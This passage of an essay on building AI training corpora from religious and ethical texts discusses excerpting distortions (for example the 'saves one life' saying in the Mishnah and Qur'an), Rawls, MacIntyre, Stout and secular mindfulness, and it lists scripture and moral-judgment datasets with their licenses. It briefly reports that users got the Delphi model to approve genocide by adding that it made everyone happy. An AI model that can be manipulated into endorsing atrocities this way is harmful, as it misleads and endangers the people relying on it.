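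The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea a more exact form, which he called an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens with different religions and philosophies could support the same principles of justice for their own reasons. A Christian might support freedom of conscience because he believes God wants faith to be free, and a follower of Mill because it lets people develop as individuals. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side would abandon if it became strong enough to win. In an overlapping consensus, citizens' own beliefs give them a reason to keep supporting the principles even if the balance of power shifts.

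Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a constitutional democracy, and he considered only "reasonable" doctrines, whose followers accept fair terms of cooperation with people who disagree. His argument is little help to anyone who wants a complete ethic that all traditions already share. It does suggest that a curator need not remove the reasons behind a rule to make the rule acceptable to everyone, since each group stays committed to it for its own reasons.

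In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer explained how people can understand one another's moral demands across cultures. He recalled seeing marchers in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests, and he could imagine marching with them. But if the same marchers later argued about how to pay for health care, they would draw on Czech history and ideas that he might not share. Walzer called the morality he recognized in the signs "thin" and the morality that draws on a particular culture "thick".

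Walzer thought that people grow up with a thick morality, full of local detail, rather than starting with a thin one and adding the detail later. In his view, the thin part becomes visible only on particular occasions, usually when people face an obvious wrong. If he is right, a curator who collects only the shared rules gets a morality that no community has ever lived by. Those rules leave out, among other things, the order of priority among values. Curry and his colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, although they could not measure this with their data.

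A model trained only on shared rules would still have to rank them, and its reasons might not match those of any tradition. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch, as its subtitle indicates, between the moral grounds for people's ethical judgments and those for a language model's. Such differences may go unnoticed until the reasons lead to different answers in a particular case.

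### Lying to save a life

Hindu, Christian, Jewish and Muslim authorities all condemn lying and value human life, but they disagree about what to do when a killer demands to know where his intended victim is hiding.

Lipner (2019), in *The Truth of Dharma and the Dharma of Truth*, examines the best-known Hindu treatment, from the Mahabharata. The warrior Arjuna has secretly vowed to behead anyone who tells him to give up his bow. During a battle, his elder brother Yudhishthira, furious with him, tells him to give it up. Arjuna draws his sword because he considers breaking a vow a kind of falsehood, then asks for advice from his charioteer Krishna, who is God in human form.

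Krishna tells Arjuna about Kaushika, an ascetic who had vowed always to speak the truth. When bandits asked which way some fugitives had gone, Kaushika told them, and the bandits killed the fugitives. Kaushika went to hell for it. Lipner concludes that dharma depends on context and ultimately aims at the welfare of the world. Krishna advises Arjuna to insult his brother instead of killing him, on the ground that disrespect is a kind of death for an elder, so Arjuna does not have to break his vow outright.

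Augustine, the fifth-century bishop whose views shaped Western Christian teaching on lying, would have told Kaushika not to lie. In his treatise on the subject, he praises Firmus, a bishop who hid a man from the emperor's officers. Firmus told them that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and he kept silent under torture. The emperor was so impressed that he pardoned the fugitive. Refusing to lie isn't callous for someone who believes, as Augustine did, that a lie harms the liar's soul and that nobody should risk eternal life to save another person's earthly one.

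Jewish law permits the lie and would normally require it, because saving a life overrides all the commandments except those against idolatry, murder and certain sexual offenses. Al-Nawawi, the thirteenth-century Muslim scholar whose hadith collection includes the saying about loving for one's brother what one loves for oneself, held that a person must lie to protect a Muslim hiding from an oppressor who wants to kill him. He reasoned that speech is a means to an end, so a lie becomes obligatory when it is the only way to achieve something obligatory.

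The Golden Rule does not settle whether a host should lie to protect someone in hiding. Most people in hiding would want the host to lie, but Augustine could reply that he would not want anyone to endanger their own soul by lying for him. A believer who shares Küng's commitments to truthfulness and respect for life still has to decide which comes first.

The traditions are also divided internally. The 1992 first edition of the modern Catholic catechism defined a lie as misleading someone "who has the right to know the truth", which would seem to excuse Firmus if he had misled the officers. The 1997 revision dropped those words. Among Buddhists, the Theravada scriptures hold that a future Buddha never breaks his commitment to truthfulness, while the Mahayana philosopher Asanga allowed a bodhisattva to lie to save others.

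Most people today would probably side with Krishna and al-Nawawi in allowing a lie to save a life, and a developer may want a model to do the same. A woman sheltering a neighbor from a violent husband may need to know what to tell the husband at the door, and a chatbot that only affirms the value of honesty and of life won't help her much. But a developer who settles on an answer is choosing among the traditions and can't claim that they all share it. A corpus meant to teach the traditions should keep each ruling with its case and its reasons. Otherwise a model might learn that Augustine forbade such a lie without learning that he feared for the liar's soul.

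## What happens to a passage taken out of its tradition

Like Augustine's ruling, the saying "Whoever saves one life saves the world entire" changes when somebody copies out only the conclusion. It became famous through the film *Schindler's List*, and people credit it to Judaism, to Islam or to both. Each tradition does have the saying in an authoritative text, but it is not a general remark about rescuing people in either one.

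### One saying in the Mishnah and the Qur'an

The Jewish version comes from the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law compiled around 200 CE. The Posen Library's *The Admonition to Witnesses in Capital Cases* gives the whole passage in English. In it, judges warn witnesses in a trial that may end in execution not to offer guesswork or hearsay. They explain that in a dispute over money, a man can atone by paying, but in a capital case a witness answers for the blood of anyone wrongly condemned and of all the descendants that person would have had.

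The judges base their proof on a Hebrew plural in Genesis. After Cain kills Abel, God tells him that his brother's "bloods" cry out, which the judges take to mean Abel's blood and that of his unborn children. They say this is why God began with a single human being, to teach that anyone who destroys one life has in effect destroyed a world, and anyone who saves one has saved a world. Modern quotations usually keep only the part about saving a life, although the judges need the part about destroying one.

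Witnesses who have heard all this may prefer to keep quiet, so the judges end by urging them to testify. They remind the witnesses that Leviticus makes it a sin to withhold testimony, and they quote a proverb about rejoicing when the wicked perish. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.4.5*, Jewish law treats a wrongful execution as abhorrent but holds that a rightful one improves the world. So a line that people now quote against killing comes from a speech preparing witnesses to help a court execute a guilty man.

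The wording also varies. In most printed editions, the saying covers only a life "from Israel". Benedict Roth writes in The Jewish Chronicle that the earliest dated copy with this restriction is a Talmud manuscript from the end of the twelfth century, when manuscripts of the Mishnah itself still lacked it. The first two printed editions of the Mishnah also lack it, but Daniel Bomberg then included it in his printing of the Babylonian Talmud, and later printers copied him.

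Nobody knows for certain why the words "from Israel" were added. Roth suspects chance, perhaps helped by the persecution of medieval Jews. A reader's comment on Abraham's *Different Versions in the Talmud* quotes the scholar Ephraim Urbach, who thought the courtroom setting might explain it. The witnesses were Jews testifying about one Jew who had killed another, so someone could have added the words without intending to change the moral.

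The Qur'an has nearly the same saying at 5:32, also just after the story of Cain. In the translation that Georgetown University's Berkley Center gives, God recalls a decree "to the Children of Israel" that killing a person is like killing all mankind, "unless in retribution for murder or spreading corruption in the land", and that saving a life is like saving all mankind. Later in the verse, God complains that many Israelites continued to commit excesses after his messengers had come to them. The next verse lists punishments for people who wage war against God and his Messenger and spread corruption: death, crucifixion, the amputation of a hand and the opposite foot, or banishment. Verse 34 exempts those who repent before anyone overpowers them.

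In *QS 8 Q 5:32*, a set of comments on the verse by several scholars, Cuypers argues that the exception prepares the reader for those punishments. How widely the exception applies depends on what counts as "corruption". Classical jurists mostly applied the punishments to highway robbers, while courts in today's Iran have sentenced people to death for "corruption on earth" in political cases.

Another contributor to the commentary, Reuven Firestone, points out that the argument from "bloods" does not work in Arabic and that the Qur'an has no equivalent. The conclusion passed from one tradition to the other without the wordplay that had supported it. The contributors disagree about what else changed. Cuypers and Michael Pregill think the Qur'an widened a Jewish rule to all humanity. Holger Zellentin thinks the Qur'an follows the older, universal wording, which rabbis in Babylonia later narrowed.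 The early manuscripts of the Mishnah support Zellentin's view. He adds that most manuscripts of the Babylonian Talmud have a mixed version, in which destroying any life is like destroying a world, but only saving an Israelite is like saving a world.

Someone who read only the famous line would probably conclude that Judaism and Islam both reject the death penalty. Some Jews and Muslims do reject it, but the line is poor evidence of that.

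### Five kinds of loss

The example shows most of what can go wrong when an editor lifts a passage out.

1. **Conditions cut away.** The excerpt omits a limit on when or to whom a statement applies, such as the Qur'an's exception for murder and corruption.
2. **Commentary removed.** The excerpt omits the discussion through which a community decides what a text requires. Elsewhere in the Mishnah, Rabbis Tarfon and Akiva declare that if they had sat on the high court, nobody would ever have been executed. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel retorts that they would have multiplied murderers in Israel.
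3. **Speaker or genre changed.** Readers take the words for a different kind of statement, or for somebody else's. A warning to witnesses becomes a maxim for everybody. The Book of Job is full of this danger, because Job's friends make many quotable speeches and God tells them at the end that they have not spoken rightly.
4. **Translation choices hidden.** The reader cannot see that an editor or translator chose between possible wordings. Quran.is' *Surah Al-Ma'idah, Verse 32* sets several English versions side by side, and in one of them, by Shabbir Ahmed, God gives the decree to the Israelites "for all humanity", a phrase with no counterpart in the Arabic of the verse.
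5. **Practice left out.** The excerpt omits what people did with the words. The judges spoke to somebody who was about to testify and whom they would then cross-examine. No Jewish court has tried capital cases under these rules for many centuries, so in this instance Jews have lost the practice too.

Any quotation loses something, and most losses are harmless. An editor can check whether a loss matters by restoring the missing part and seeing whether it would change what a reader does or believes in a particular case. The Mishnah's judges also say that people who stamp coins with one seal get identical coins, while God stamps everyone with the seal of the first man and no two people are alike. Leaving out that comparison wouldn't change anyone's view of whom to rescue, but leaving out "from Israel" might. Editors can also help by marking their cuts, as Müller did with some of his, so that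 readers know to look further.

### The case that excerpts distort

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines that the public blames scientists for a series of disasters and destroys their laboratories and books. Later generations try to revive science from what remains. In the passage quoted in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*, they have "half-chapters from books, single pages from articles", and they know about experiments but not the theories that gave them a point. They hold debates and teach their children bits of the periodic table, and nobody realizes that none of this is science. MacIntyre thought modern moral language was in the same condition. Church Life Journal traces the story to Walter Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, in which monks preserve scientific texts that they do not understand.

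He reasoned from how he thought moral rules once worked. Aristotle's ethics, and the Jewish, Christian and Muslim versions of it, describe what untrained people are like, what they would be like if they fulfilled their purpose, and the rules for getting from one to the other. If people stop believing in the purpose, they still have the rules but can no longer say what the rules are for. They start defending the rules by appeal to rights, usefulness or feeling, and never settle their disagreements.

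MacIntyre compared the result to taboo in Polynesia. The islanders Captain Cook met could not tell his sailors why certain things were forbidden, and MacIntyre was struck by how easily the Hawaiian king Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in 1819. (It was less easy than that, since the king had to defeat a rebellion.)

In *Whose justice?*, published in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams sums up MacIntyre's picture as a heap of ruins that do not even come from one building. The comparison is uncomfortable for the curator of an anthology of sayings from twenty traditions, because the anthology is deliberately such a heap.

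MacIntyre's story doesn't settle the matter, though, because the people in it don't know that anything is missing, whereas a curator does and can usually fetch the rest of the chapter. MacIntyre also had no objection to combining traditions as such. He greatly admired Thomas Aquinas, who joined Aristotle's philosophy to Augustine's theology. But he thought that anyone who combines two traditions has to know both from the inside, just as a good translator has to be fluent in two languages. Lindbeck's comparison of religions to languages leads to much the same requirement.

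Webb Keane criticizes the "rule book" view of religion more for losing practice than for losing text. Fauria quotes him on the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways adherents live, which scholars have long refused to separate from adherents' principles. A family that keeps kosher has to decide what to do at a cousin's wedding where the food isn't kosher, and will probably consider the cousin's feelings along with the law. A corpus may contain all the dietary laws but very little about how families make such decisions.

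The legal scholar Paolo Carozza told Fauria that a living tradition can organically absorb outside ideas and grow, while AI often "throws it all together, mixes it all up" and so makes sense of none of it. He fears that this mixing will make each tradition lose its defining features and become more like the others, or more like Western religion.

Carozza therefore accepts borrowing but objects to how it happens. "Organic" is a vague word, but it can mean that a community's members argue about a foreign idea for years before adopting it, and that some of them have the standing to reject it. Nobody in the community has that chance while a developer trains a model. However, a model trained on many traditions need not blend them in its answers, since it can learn to write as a Lutheran and as a Shafi'i jurist from the same corpus. Researchers can measure whether models do flatten traditions in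 their answers.

Liz Bucar, a religious ethicist at Northeastern University whose book *Stealing My Religion* (2022) is about people who take up other people's religious practices, focuses more on who gets hurt. Her essay for the University of Chicago Divinity School, *What is Religious Appropriation and Why Does it Matter?*, defines religious borrowing as adopting a practice without committing to its doctrines, values, authorities or institutions. Borrowing may be harmless, and a community may even welcome it. She calls it appropriation when it causes harm or offense by making an existing injustice worse, even if the borrower meant well. In the gravest cases, she argues, belittling a practice can shatter a believer's sense of who they are.

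Bucar's examples come from conduct rather than texts. In Religion News Service's *In 'Stealing My Religion,' Liz Bucar takes on murky forms of appropriation*, she describes non-Muslim women who wore headscarves to protest hostility to Muslims. Some Muslim women felt that the protesters had made themselves the center of attention, and about half of Muslim women in the United States do not wear a headscarf anyway.

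She is equally critical of her own teaching. She once removed the Sanskrit names and classical texts from a yoga class she taught, thinking it more respectful not to seem to speak for South Asian culture. She later thought she had treated yoga's religious content as something dangerous that a white teacher had made safe. She concluded that appropriation is "not only what you borrow, but what you leave behind."

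Commonweal's reviewer was not persuaded by every case in the book. Bucar taught a course in which she led students along the Camino de Santiago, the Catholic pilgrimage route in Spain, and she now regards the course as appropriation. The reviewer asks who the victim was, since the Church invites people of any faith to walk the route and gives them certificates when they finish.

Accuracy and harm are separate matters, and a curator has to check a passage for both. The short version of the Mishnah's saying is inaccurate, but it is hard to name anyone it has injured. An accurate transcript of a ceremony that a Native American community keeps private could do real harm, especially because the United States government spent decades suppressing such ceremonies.

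### The case for taking what one needs

In *Ethics after Babel* (1988), Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religion at Princeton, argues that everyone who thinks seriously about morality works with fragments. He calls this moral bricolage, after the French word for a handyman's work with whatever is available. Bricoleurs take odds and ends and "put some of them together to serve the purposes of the moment," according to his definition, quoted in the London Review of Books. The alternative, in Stout's view, is a moral Esperanto, a system such as Kant's that is meant to belong to no particular people and rise above all traditions. He does not think anyone has built one.

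Martin Luther King, one of Stout's examples, shows how well a passage can be used outside its original setting. In 1963 he told the crowd in Washington that they would not be satisfied until justice rolled down like waters. The line is from Amos, who in the eighth century BCE was attacking the religious festivals of a kingdom that cheated its poor. King left out most of the chapter, including the festivals and the kingdom, and used the line against racial segregation in a speech that also drew on the Declaration of Independence. Yet few readers of Amos would say he got the prophet wrong.

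Stout's other major example is Aquinas. According to *Forester, Bricoleur, and Country Bumpkin* (2008), Stout saw Aquinas as taking what he needed from Augustine and Aristotle, unsystematically, to answer particular questions. Many people at the time thought he had taken too much from Aristotle, and in 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned many of the ideas that had come from the new learning. Six centuries later, Pope Leo XIII called Aquinas the "master and prince" of the Scholastic teachers. People in 1277 might well have disagreed with Catholics today about whether this borrowing distorted Christianity.

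MacIntyre and Stout thus admire the same man for what looks like the same act, but disagree about how much agreement it required. MacIntyre thinks moral argument requires a shared tradition with an agreed purpose. *Doing God in Public* (Rowland Jones, 2011) reports Stout's reply that modern people already agree about the good more than MacIntyre thinks, and need less agreement than he thinks in order to reason together.

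Reviewing Stout for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Alan Donagan objected that the materials available on abortion are the principles of two opposed sides. Some of those principles contradict one another, so nothing a bricoleur builds from them will be consistent with them all, and someone has to investigate which are true. The objection doesn't count against borrowing when the pieces fit together, as King's did, but it does mean that a collection of good passages will not resolve a dispute that divides the people who wrote them.

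Traditions also excerpt and borrow from one another and from their own texts. Most scholars think part of the Book of Proverbs (22:17 to 24:22) draws on the *Instruction of Amenemope*, an Egyptian book of advice several centuries older. Both books warn against robbing the poor and moving boundary stones, and both describe riches flying away, like geese in the Egyptian text and like an eagle in Proverbs. The Israelite editor dropped the Egyptian gods and warned instead that the Lord would take up the case of the poor. Jews and Christians have read the result as scripture ever since.

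The people who compile Christian lectionaries, which are schedules of short readings for worship, leave some passages out. The Catholic Church's daily prayer, as revised after the Second Vatican Council, omits three whole psalms because of their curses. It also omits the end of Psalm 137, which blesses whoever dashes Babylon's infants against the rock.

Among Muslims, al-Nawawi's *Forty Hadith* (which contains 42) has been a beginner's text since the thirteenth century. Al-Nawawi removed the chains of transmission, the lists of who heard each saying from whom, to make the sayings easier to memorize. He kept the name of the companion of Muhammad who reported each one, and usually the collection it came from. Later scholars wrote long commentaries on the book.

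By these standards, the Qur'an's use of the Mishnah's saying is quite ordinary. The Qur'an gives the saying a new speaker, a new purpose and an added condition, and leaves out the grammatical argument. A believing Muslim would not call this borrowing, since God may repeat what he once decreed.

These examples show that taking a passage out of its setting does not by itself distort it. But people who knew the whole tradition made these selections for people who could find the rest. A Catholic whose prayers omit the end of Psalm 137 can still read it in a Bible, and a student who has memorized al-Nawawi's forty sayings has a teacher who knows thousands more. The examples therefore don't show that a curator for an AI company can select passages as safely.

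### Mindfulness without Buddhism

Secular mindfulness is probably the best-studied example of a practice taken out of a religion. In 1979 Jon Kabat-Zinn began teaching a course at the University of Massachusetts Medical School that adapted Buddhist meditation to treat stress and pain. *Believing in the Powers of Mindfulness* quotes his later admission that he "bent over backward" to find language that would not sound Buddhist or "flakey". Clinical programs now usually define mindfulness as paying attention to the present moment without judging it. *Bridging traditions* explains that in Buddhism, mindfulness is part of an ethical and religious path to liberation from suffering.

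In *Beyond McMindfulness*, Purser and Loy accept that mindfulness courses reduce stress and improve concentration. They object to what they call a "Faustian bargain", in which teachers have separated the technique from its ethics. Buddhists distinguish right mindfulness from wrong mindfulness. A sniper waiting for a target may be extremely attentive, but attention is right only when it comes with wholesome intentions, self-restraint and an honest livelihood. A company that leaves out these ethics can treat stress as an employee's personal problem and never ask why the work is so stressful. The training might then reinforce the greed that Buddhist practice is meant to overcome.

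Purser and Loy point out that nobody had published studies to support consultants' promises that mindfulness would make companies kinder and more productive. But they also cite no studies for their own suggestion that it subdues discontented workers.

Their argument also depends on comparing the copy with an original, and it is unclear which original to use. Sharf (2015), in *Is mindfulness Buddhist?*, traces the "bare attention" taught in modern courses to reform movements in Burma in the first half of the twentieth century, and finds it arguably at odds with older Theravada doctrine and practice. He also finds precedents for it in medieval Chinese Zen. Buddhists had therefore made the main change before any American doctor took an interest, and one could say that American hospitals have faithfully copied the Burmese version.

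T. W. Rhys Davids chose the English word "mindfulness" to translate the Pali term *sati* in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to *Meditators' Non-academic Definition of Mindfulness*. *Sati* is also connected with memory, and in *The Questions of King Milinda*, an early Buddhist dialogue, a monk tells the king that it lets a person distinguish wholesome states of mind from unwholesome ones. This explanation is hard to reconcile with describing mindfulness as "without judging". *Mindfulness or Sati?* (2021), which draws on fieldwork with more than 700 people in Thailand, Myanmar, Sri Lanka and the United States, finds that the two words share some associations but differ on such things as time, ethics and the self.

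Defenders of the courses have a good scriptural precedent. In an early discourse, King Pasenadi arrives puffing after an enormous meal, and the Buddha composes a short verse for him about eating mindfully and in moderation. The king pays a young man to recite it whenever he dines, and loses weight. Nothing in the story concerns liberation, and Pasenadi, who fought wars, was not a model of Buddhist conduct. Defenders also say that the Buddha did not ask meditators to campaign against unjust institutions, so Purser and Loy are criticizing the courses for an omission he also made.

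Their other defense is that the courses do not claim to be Buddhist. *Mindfulness-based interventions* pairs this with the Buddhist scholar Thupten Jinpa's question of whether anyone may extract a technique and then say it captures the essence of Buddhist teaching. Both points seem right. A nurse who tells a patient that an exercise may ease his pain does not misrepresent Buddhism, but a consultant who sells the same exercise as the heart of Buddhism does. Purser and Loy describe consultants who advertise their training as "Buddhist-inspired" and then, sometimes immediately, assure clients that it has no ties to Buddhism.

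The comparison with a corpus is limited in one major way, because mindfulness teachers kept a practice and dropped most of the texts, while a curator keeps the texts without the practice. Mindfulness students can at least try the practice and find out what it does.

### By whose standard

People who accuse an editor of distorting a passage may be judging it by what the author meant, by what the community now takes it to mean, or by the tradition's own rules for interpreting it. These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same passage.

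If the Mishnah's saying about saving a life should be read as its author meant it, the printed words "from Israel" are probably a corruption, and the universal version in *Schindler's List* is closer to the original on this point than most printed Mishnahs are. If it should be read as the Jewish community reads it now, there is no single answer, because many Jews know it as a statement about all human life, while students of the standard editions read "from Israel."

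The tradition's own rules do not settle which version to follow either. When the Babylonian and Jerusalem Talmuds conflict, Jewish authorities generally follow the Babylonian, which favors the narrower text. But Abraham, a rabbi answering a question about manuscripts in general, says a person is bound by the version that seems most accurate to him. He compares this to a student having to choose between conflicting medieval commentaries.

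The Qur'anic verse raises similar difficulties. Many Muslims now quote it as a condemnation of terrorism, usually without the exception. Muslim legal theorists have disagreed for centuries about a prior, more technical question, which is whether a law that God gave to an earlier people binds Muslims when the Qur'an reports it without repealing it.

For a corpus meant to teach what traditions hold, each tradition's own rules are the best standard, because its members use them to tell a mistaken reading from a permissible one. But scholars and clergy make those rules, so Bucar pays particular attention to people at the margins of a community, such as women and Black practitioners. Historians' findings about what the author meant also belong in the corpus because many believers care about them, but under a separate label because some do not.

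Fidelity matters less if the corpus is only supposed to make a model behave well. A developer could train a model on "whoever saves one life saves the world entire" as modern moral advice, and it would be good advice. The distortion begins when the developer or the model tells people that the Mishnah and the Qur'an teach this.

### Remedies and what they cost

A curator can take a longer excerpt, attach commentary, record disagreements, and label the source, translator and genre. Doing this for the opening example gives two entries like these.

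| | Mishnah Sanhedrin 4:5 | Qur'an 5:32–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | The judges' whole speech | All three verses, preceded by the story of Cain (5:27–31) |
| Speaker and genre | Judges warning witnesses in a capital trial | God recalling a decree to the Israelites, then a law on punishment |
| Translator | Joshua Kulp, adapted by the Posen Library | M. A. S. Abdel Haleem |
| Wording | Most printed editions have "from Israel"; early manuscripts do not | "Corruption in the land" translates *fasad fi al-ard* |
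| Commentary | Judges must prevent wrongful executions, but witnesses may not withhold what they know | Classical jurists mostly apply the punishments to highway robbers |
| Disagreement | Tarfon and Akiva would execute nobody; Shimon ben Gamliel says this would multiply murderers | Whether laws given to the Israelites bind Muslims |

The judges' speech is about 430 words long in English, and the famous line is eight. An anthology of 4,000 such lines would contain 32,000 words, which is room for about 75 passages at full length. This difference hardly matters in continued pretraining, where the whole collection would be tiny even at full length, but it matters a good deal in a prompt or a small set of fine-tuning examples. A model trained on the entire speech also gets more practice at predicting rules of evidence than at predicting the sentence about saving a life. That balance is faithful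 to the Mishnah, but it may not suit a developer who wanted the model to learn the sentence.

A curator who attaches commentary to a passage has to choose whose commentary to use. The Posen Library introduces the passage as highlighting the absolute value of every human life, but its translation includes the words "from Israel". Both are defensible, but a reader who notices the mismatch needs to know about the manuscripts. The curator should also keep the commentary and passage in one document. Otherwise, a model may train on the passage a hundred times for every time it trains on the explanation.

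Recording disagreement can also mislead, by making a rare opinion look as common as the usual one. Each entry therefore needs a rough indication of who holds each view and how common it is. This is often hard to establish, and the people best placed to judge usually take a side in the disagreement.

Labels are the easiest remedy. The Posen Library's page already credits the translator, source website and license. But software that prepares training data often strips out text that looks like a caption or credit, so the curator has to write the label into the passage as ordinary prose, such as "In this speech, judges warn witnesses before a capital trial." Bucar now does something similar when she teaches yoga. According to Commonweal, she gives each posture its Sanskrit name as well as its English one and opens with a quotation from the Bhagavad Gita.

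None of these remedies restores a lost practice, though a description of it helps a little. A model would learn more about the judges' speech from an account by someone who has sat on a rabbinical court, or who has had to decide whether to testify against a neighbor, than from another translation of the speech.

The largest cost is expert time. If a trained person needs two hours to prepare an entry like those in the table, 4,000 passages would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, not counting review by someone from a second institution. A project that can pay for only a tenth of that would do better to prepare 400 passages properly than to print all 4,000 as single lines.

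## Existing datasets of scripture and ethics, and permission to use them

Preparing 400 passages with commentary would take about 800 hours, so a curator will want to start from text that others have already digitized. Much is available, but nearly all of it is in collections that cover a single tradition, and people built most of these for study, worship or translation software, not for teaching a model how to behave.

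### What is available

Existing datasets cover the Bible far better than any other scripture. Translators almost always keep the same chapters and verses, so software can line up hundreds of versions verse by verse to make a parallel corpus, a collection of the same sentences in several languages. In 2020 a team at Johns Hopkins University assembled one in more than 1,600 languages. United Bible Societies, a worldwide association of Bible publishers, now also tries to attract AI developers. The Digital Bible Library's *AI Modeling* offers them its open-access texts "without any restrictions".

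Two small datasets combine texts from different traditions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *A study of Asian Religious and Biblical Texts* (2019) has extracts from eight works, and *Sacred Texts for LLMs* (2026) has four texts formatted so that a chatbot can retrieve them when needed.

The sizes in the table are approximate because most of these collections are still growing. Many have Creative Commons licenses, which are standard terms for sharing a work. "BY" requires users to give credit, "NC" prohibits commercial use, "ND" prohibits sharing altered versions, and "SA" requires altered versions to carry the same license.

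| Collection | Contents | Size | Languages | License | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBible corpus | Bible translations, many of them partial | 1,009 translations | 833 | Varies by translation | Translating the Bible into small languages |
| Digital Bible Library | Bible text, audio, video and braille | Thousands of items | Well over 1,000 | Open-access part unrestricted; the rest by agreement | Publishing Bibles |
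| Tanzil | The Qur'an, with translations | 6,236 verses | Arabic and more than 40 others | Arabic verbatim only, with credit; translations non-commercial | An accurate reference text |
| OpenITI | Premodern books from the Islamic world | Over 10,000 files | Mostly Arabic, some Persian | BY-NC-SA | Historical research |
| Sefaria | Hebrew Bible, Talmud, law codes, commentaries | Hundreds of millions of words | Hebrew, Aramaic, English | Varies by text | Jewish study |
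| BDRC | Tibetan Buddhist works | 3.4 GB of checked text in early 2026 | Tibetan | Public domain on release | Training AI models |
| 84000 | Translations from the Tibetan canon | 385 texts | English | BY-NC-ND | General readers |
| CBETA | The Chinese Buddhist canon | Over 200 million characters | Classical Chinese | Non-commercial | Buddhist study |
| Chinese Text Project | Confucian, Daoist and other premodern works | Tens of thousands of titles | Chinese, some English | Free to read; limits on bulk downloads | Reading and research |
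| GRETIL | Hindu, Buddhist and Jain works | Hundreds of texts | Mostly Sanskrit | BY-NC-SA | Research on India |
| UCI Machine Learning Repository set | Extracts from eight works | 590 fragments | English | BY | Text classification |
| *Sacred Texts for LLMs* | Qur'an, Hebrew Bible, Greek New Testament, an English Bible | Four texts | Arabic, Hebrew, Greek, English | Varies by text | Supplying text to chatbots |

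A company that followed these licenses strictly would have plenty of Bible text and much less of anything else, because OpenITI, CBETA, GRETIL and 84000 all prohibit commercial use. 84000 could waive this restriction for a developer it trusted, if asked. *Sacred Texts for LLMs* is a small example of the same effect. Its first release favors "legal clarity over breadth", according to its notes, and all four of its texts are Jewish, Christian or Muslim.

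The BDRC corpus will be the main exception, since the center plans to put it in the public domain when the project ends in 2027. Its staff combine careful manual transcriptions with text from optical character recognition, software that reads scanned pages, which they have run on more than 26 million images. They compare the copies of each work and merge them into one standard version. This removes duplicates, which would otherwise give the most reprinted works extra weight in training. But merging can hide a disagreement between copies, such as the one over "from Israel" in the Mishnah, so a curator would want the rejected readings too.

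Some small labs have begun to sell or share text they have already processed. Awakened Intelligence advertises about 260,000 entries of "curated wisdom" and gives away about 5,000 distilled from public-domain works of ethics and philosophy. It also offers two other free samples, drawn from machine-learning and physics papers. Each entry has a score for "warmth", meaning how well it applies to real human decisions. A lab that selects entries by warmth will tend to keep maxims without the arguments around them.

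Sophia AGI has the more modest aim of teaching models which author wrote which text. Its examples include questions about whether Confucius wrote the *Mencius* or Socrates the *Republic*, and its religious questions keep theological answers separate from historical ones. The dataset would suit a corpus meant to teach a model about traditions. However, labels such as "grok-cli-teacher" and "claude-teacher" suggest that other AI models wrote many of the examples, so someone should check them against the books.

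### Datasets of moral judgments

Between 2020 and 2023, several teams tried a more direct way to teach models ethics. They collected judgments on everyday situations.

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Language | License | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 (2020) | Rules of thumb about ordinary situations | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations | English | BY-SA | Teaching models social norms |
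| ETHICS (2021) | Scenarios on justice, duty, virtue, utility and common sense | More than 130,000 | English | MIT (open) | Testing models |
| Commonsense Norm Bank (2021) | Judgments pooled from earlier sets | 1.7 million | English | On request | Training Delphi |
| ValuePrism (2023) | Values, rights and duties that bear on a situation | 218,000 for 31,000 situations | English | On request | Showing conflicts between values |

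For Social Chemistry 101, crowd workers read situations taken largely from advice columns and Reddit and wrote rules about them, for example that it is rude to make loud noises early in the morning. The Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Delphi on the Norm Bank and put it online in 2021. Visitors soon found that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added that it made everybody happy. ValuePrism was partly a response to such single verdicts. For this dataset, GPT-4 listed the considerations on different sides of a situation, and people checked a sample of the lists.

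These sets mostly record what English-speaking crowd workers, many of them American, thought acceptable around 2020. They contain almost nothing about why a tradition holds a rule or who may interpret it. ETHICS also leaves out scenarios on which its annotators disagreed, so it would probably have excluded Augustine's view that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer.

Developers such as Anthropic now rely more on written principles like Claude's constitution. Recent research has also looked beyond English. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used software to translate ETHICS and a set of 148 dilemmas about breaking rules into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. They acknowledge that without human judgments collected in those languages, it is hard to say which answers are correct. UniMoral, a 2025 dataset that they also used, is better in this respect because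 it records people's own decisions, reasons and values in six languages.

### Eight books in a spreadsheet

The UCI set is one of the few public datasets that combine Asian and biblical texts. Its main files are tables showing how often each of 8,265 words occurs in each of 590 fragments. It also includes a text file of about 720 kilobytes, or roughly 130,000 words, which is about a sixth of the length of the Bible. Kaggle hosts a copy of the data, *Study of Asian Religious & Biblical Texts Data Set*, which is also described as including raw texts alongside the counts.

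The word counts are no use for training a language model, which has to predict words in order. "The master obeys the servant" and "the servant obeys the master" have identical counts. Cleaning the text loses more information. *What do Asian Religions Have in Common?* (Sah and Fokoué, 2019), the paper behind the dataset, reports removing stop words (very common words such as "the") with a standard software library. That library's English list includes "not", so cleaning would turn the Isa Upanishad's command "Do not covet the wealth of any man" into "covet wealth man".

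The text file keeps the order of the words, but its labels are not quite accurate. The text labelled "Upanishads" is Paramananda's *The Upanishads* (2002), an online edition of a book the Hindu monk published in Boston in 1919. It contains three Upanishads, with his introduction and commentary. In a sample that Sah and Fokoué print, a verse runs straight into his explanation of it. Elsewhere he quotes Jesus to explain the Isa Upanishad, so software could find a resemblance to the Bible that comes from his commentary rather than the Sanskrit text.

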